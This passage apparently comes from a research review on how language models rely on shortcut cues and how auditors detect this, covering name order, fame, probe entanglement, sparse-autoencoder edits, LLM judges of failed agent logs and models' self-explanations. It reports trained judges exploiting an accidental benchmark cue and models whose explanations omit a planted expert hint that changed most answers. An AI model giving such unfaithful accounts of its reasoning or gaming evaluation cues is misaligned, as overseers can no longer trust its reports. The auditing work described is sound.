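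Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model. Its ratio was almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, comparable to accuracy falling from 80% to about 40% when the names swapped places. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. The ratio for the model's own numbers rose with model size, to around 1.5 in the largest models. In the smallest models, a simple formula based only on the cues predicted the answer better than the model's own numbers did. Asking the models to reason step by step made them all use the numbers more.

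The evidence is strongest for order, because Lehmann and colleagues ran a counterfactual test by asking about the same pair in both orders. For fame they had to compare different pairs, and balancing the pairs removes only measured differences. *When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026) tests fame more directly by replacing a famous name with an invented one in the same text. Its "shortcut rate" is the difference between the two versions in how often the model gives the answer that its memory of the famous person would suggest.

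### Looking inside open models

Researchers with access to a model's activations can check whether a cue's direction overlaps with the direction for the task. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In one experiment, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, a label reading "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" indicated the correct answer. A third used sentence pairs in which shared words predicted agreement.

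At each layer, Singh fitted one linear probe for the task and one for the cue. If their weight vectors are $w_c$ and $w_s$, the measure is the size of the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{entanglement} = \frac{|w_c \cdot w_s|}{\|w_c\|\,\|w_s\|}$$

Taking the cosine between the cue's direction and the task direction is similar to TCAV. If the output depended only on the task direction, this cosine would be proportional to the output's sensitivity to moving the activations along the cue's direction. However, a probe's vector, like a classifier-based CAV, may not match how the cue changes the activations.

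Llama's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 49.0% when 99% of its training reviews had the capitalisation cue, compared with 93.2% when it was trained without the cue. The cue's direction also overlapped more with the task's direction as the model trained. The speaker label was also easy to decode, but its direction stayed almost at right angles to the task's, and Gemma still scored 84.2% on unaltered reviews. Singh concludes that a cue's overlap with the task direction is a better indicator of harm than how easily the cue can be decoded.

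The Llama results fit that conclusion less well. With the speaker label, Llama's accuracy was 30 points lower on clean reviews than on labelled ones, twice the gap for shared words. Yet the overlap measured in a separate run was only 0.007, so a damaging cue could have a low overlap score. Singh also reports that penalising overlap during training raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points for both capitals and shared words in both models. Such identical gains are odd, and the experiment used only one random seed, so the result needs replication.

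Sparse autoencoders can help people edit a trained model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. A person then inspected the features that influenced the classifier and removed those that concerned gender. This made the classifier more accurate on biographies without the correlation and did not require balanced training data.

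The method depends on features representing what they appear to represent. David Chanin and colleagues showed in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that a feature for a general property can stay inactive on some words that have the property, because more specific features activate instead. Deleting a feature called "female" could therefore leave part of the cue in place.

A model can also fail to use information it has about the right evidence. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (August 2026) tests whether a probe can detect from a model's activations that an unstated requirement applies. It then copies in activations from a prompt that states the requirement. If this corrects the answer, and the same change doesn't affect answers where no requirement exists, the model had the relevant information but had not applied it.

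### Moving the cue while the error stays in place

Deleting a cue from a text may also delete evidence. Xu and Gao avoided this in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (October 2026) by moving the cue. They studied language models used as judges, which read a failed AI agent's log and identify the step that caused the failure. The benchmark's designers had inserted an error at a known step in 311 logs from ALFAgent, a text-game agent. As an unintended side effect, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error in 310 of those logs. A judge could therefore be 99.7% accurate by choosing the last step with written reasoning, regardless of the log's content.

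To see whether judges used this cue, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The cue then pointed to the final step, while the error stayed where it was. Let $f(X)$ be the judge's answer for log $X$, $c(X)$ the step the cue points to, and $\tau(X)$ the edited log. The rate at which a judge follows the cue is

$$\mathcal{F} = P\big[f(\tau(X)) = c(\tau(X)) \;\big|\; f(X) = c(X),\; c(\tau(X)) \neq c(X)\big]$$

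The condition limits the test to logs where the judge originally chose the cue's step and the edit moved the cue.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Points lost after the move | Answers that followed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 | None |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the benchmark, two runs | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 | At most 8.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark, two runs | 99.7–100% | 30.9 and 35.7 | At most 8.4% |

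The trained judges' accuracy collapsed when the cue moved, which shows that they depended on it, but they rarely chose its new position. Their wrong answers were located after the error, mostly towards the end of the log. An auditor who counted only answers that followed the cue would have missed this dependence. The added text was not the main cause of the collapse, since it lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for the untrained Qwen3-8B and by 9.0 points for a word-based classifier that had no information about where reasoning stopped.

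Removing all the reasoning is a much less useful test than moving the accidental cue, because it removes evidence of the error along with the cue. It lowered the accuracy of three untrained judges, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, by 42 to 46 points, although none of them followed the cue in the tests that moved it.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A user can also ask a model why it gave an answer, even if the model is closed. The reply resembles a concept attribution in plain words. But the model writes this explanation after the answer, in a separate computation, so it may give a plausible reason without drawing on what caused the answer.

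*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) tested this with a cause known in advance. Models were given 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B. When asked to explain their answers, the models mentioned the expert in 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of cases, respectively.

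These explanations almost always failed to report what caused the answer. However, the models were small, the Qwen models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and each explanation was cut off after 48 tokens, or a few dozen words. Longer explanations might have mentioned the expert more often. Eftekharizadeh also cites work in which reasoning models acknowledged using a hint in only a minority of cases.

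An explanation that omits the expert could still have used information about the expert's opinion internally. Eftekharizadeh looked for this with three kinds of evidence, each paired with a control that removes the cue's identity:

| Apparent evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In one set of questions, the top components had 2.42 times the effect of random ones | Repeat on separate questions, requiring a ratio of at least 2 | 1.85 |
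| Copying activations from the answering stage shifted the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194 | Copy from a run in which the expert chose another option | 0.189 |
| A direction in Llama-3.2-3B recovered the expert's choice (R² of 0.95), and erasing it affected the explanation | Fit the direction with scrambled labels | 61–76% of the same effect |

None of the three results was specific enough to show that the explanation used the cue. The last one is especially relevant to CAVs. Most of the direction's effect remained when the labels were meaningless, so having a larger effect than random directions with a similar distribution was not enough to show success. The full effect was also only 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice. Scrambling the labels of a CAV's examples would be an easy extra check for concept attribution too.

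A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the main test on one measure, but the edit along the cue's direction was about three to twelve times as large as the control edits, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh leaves open the possibility that explanations sometimes draw on the real cause, because the cue might act through a route the tests did not cover.

For an auditor, a self-explanation is most useful as a source of candidate cues. If a model's explanation cites an expert's opinion, the auditor can remove the opinion and run the question again. The auditor should run the same comparison even when the explanation doesn't mention the opinion, because these models' explanations left out a cue that had changed most of their answers.
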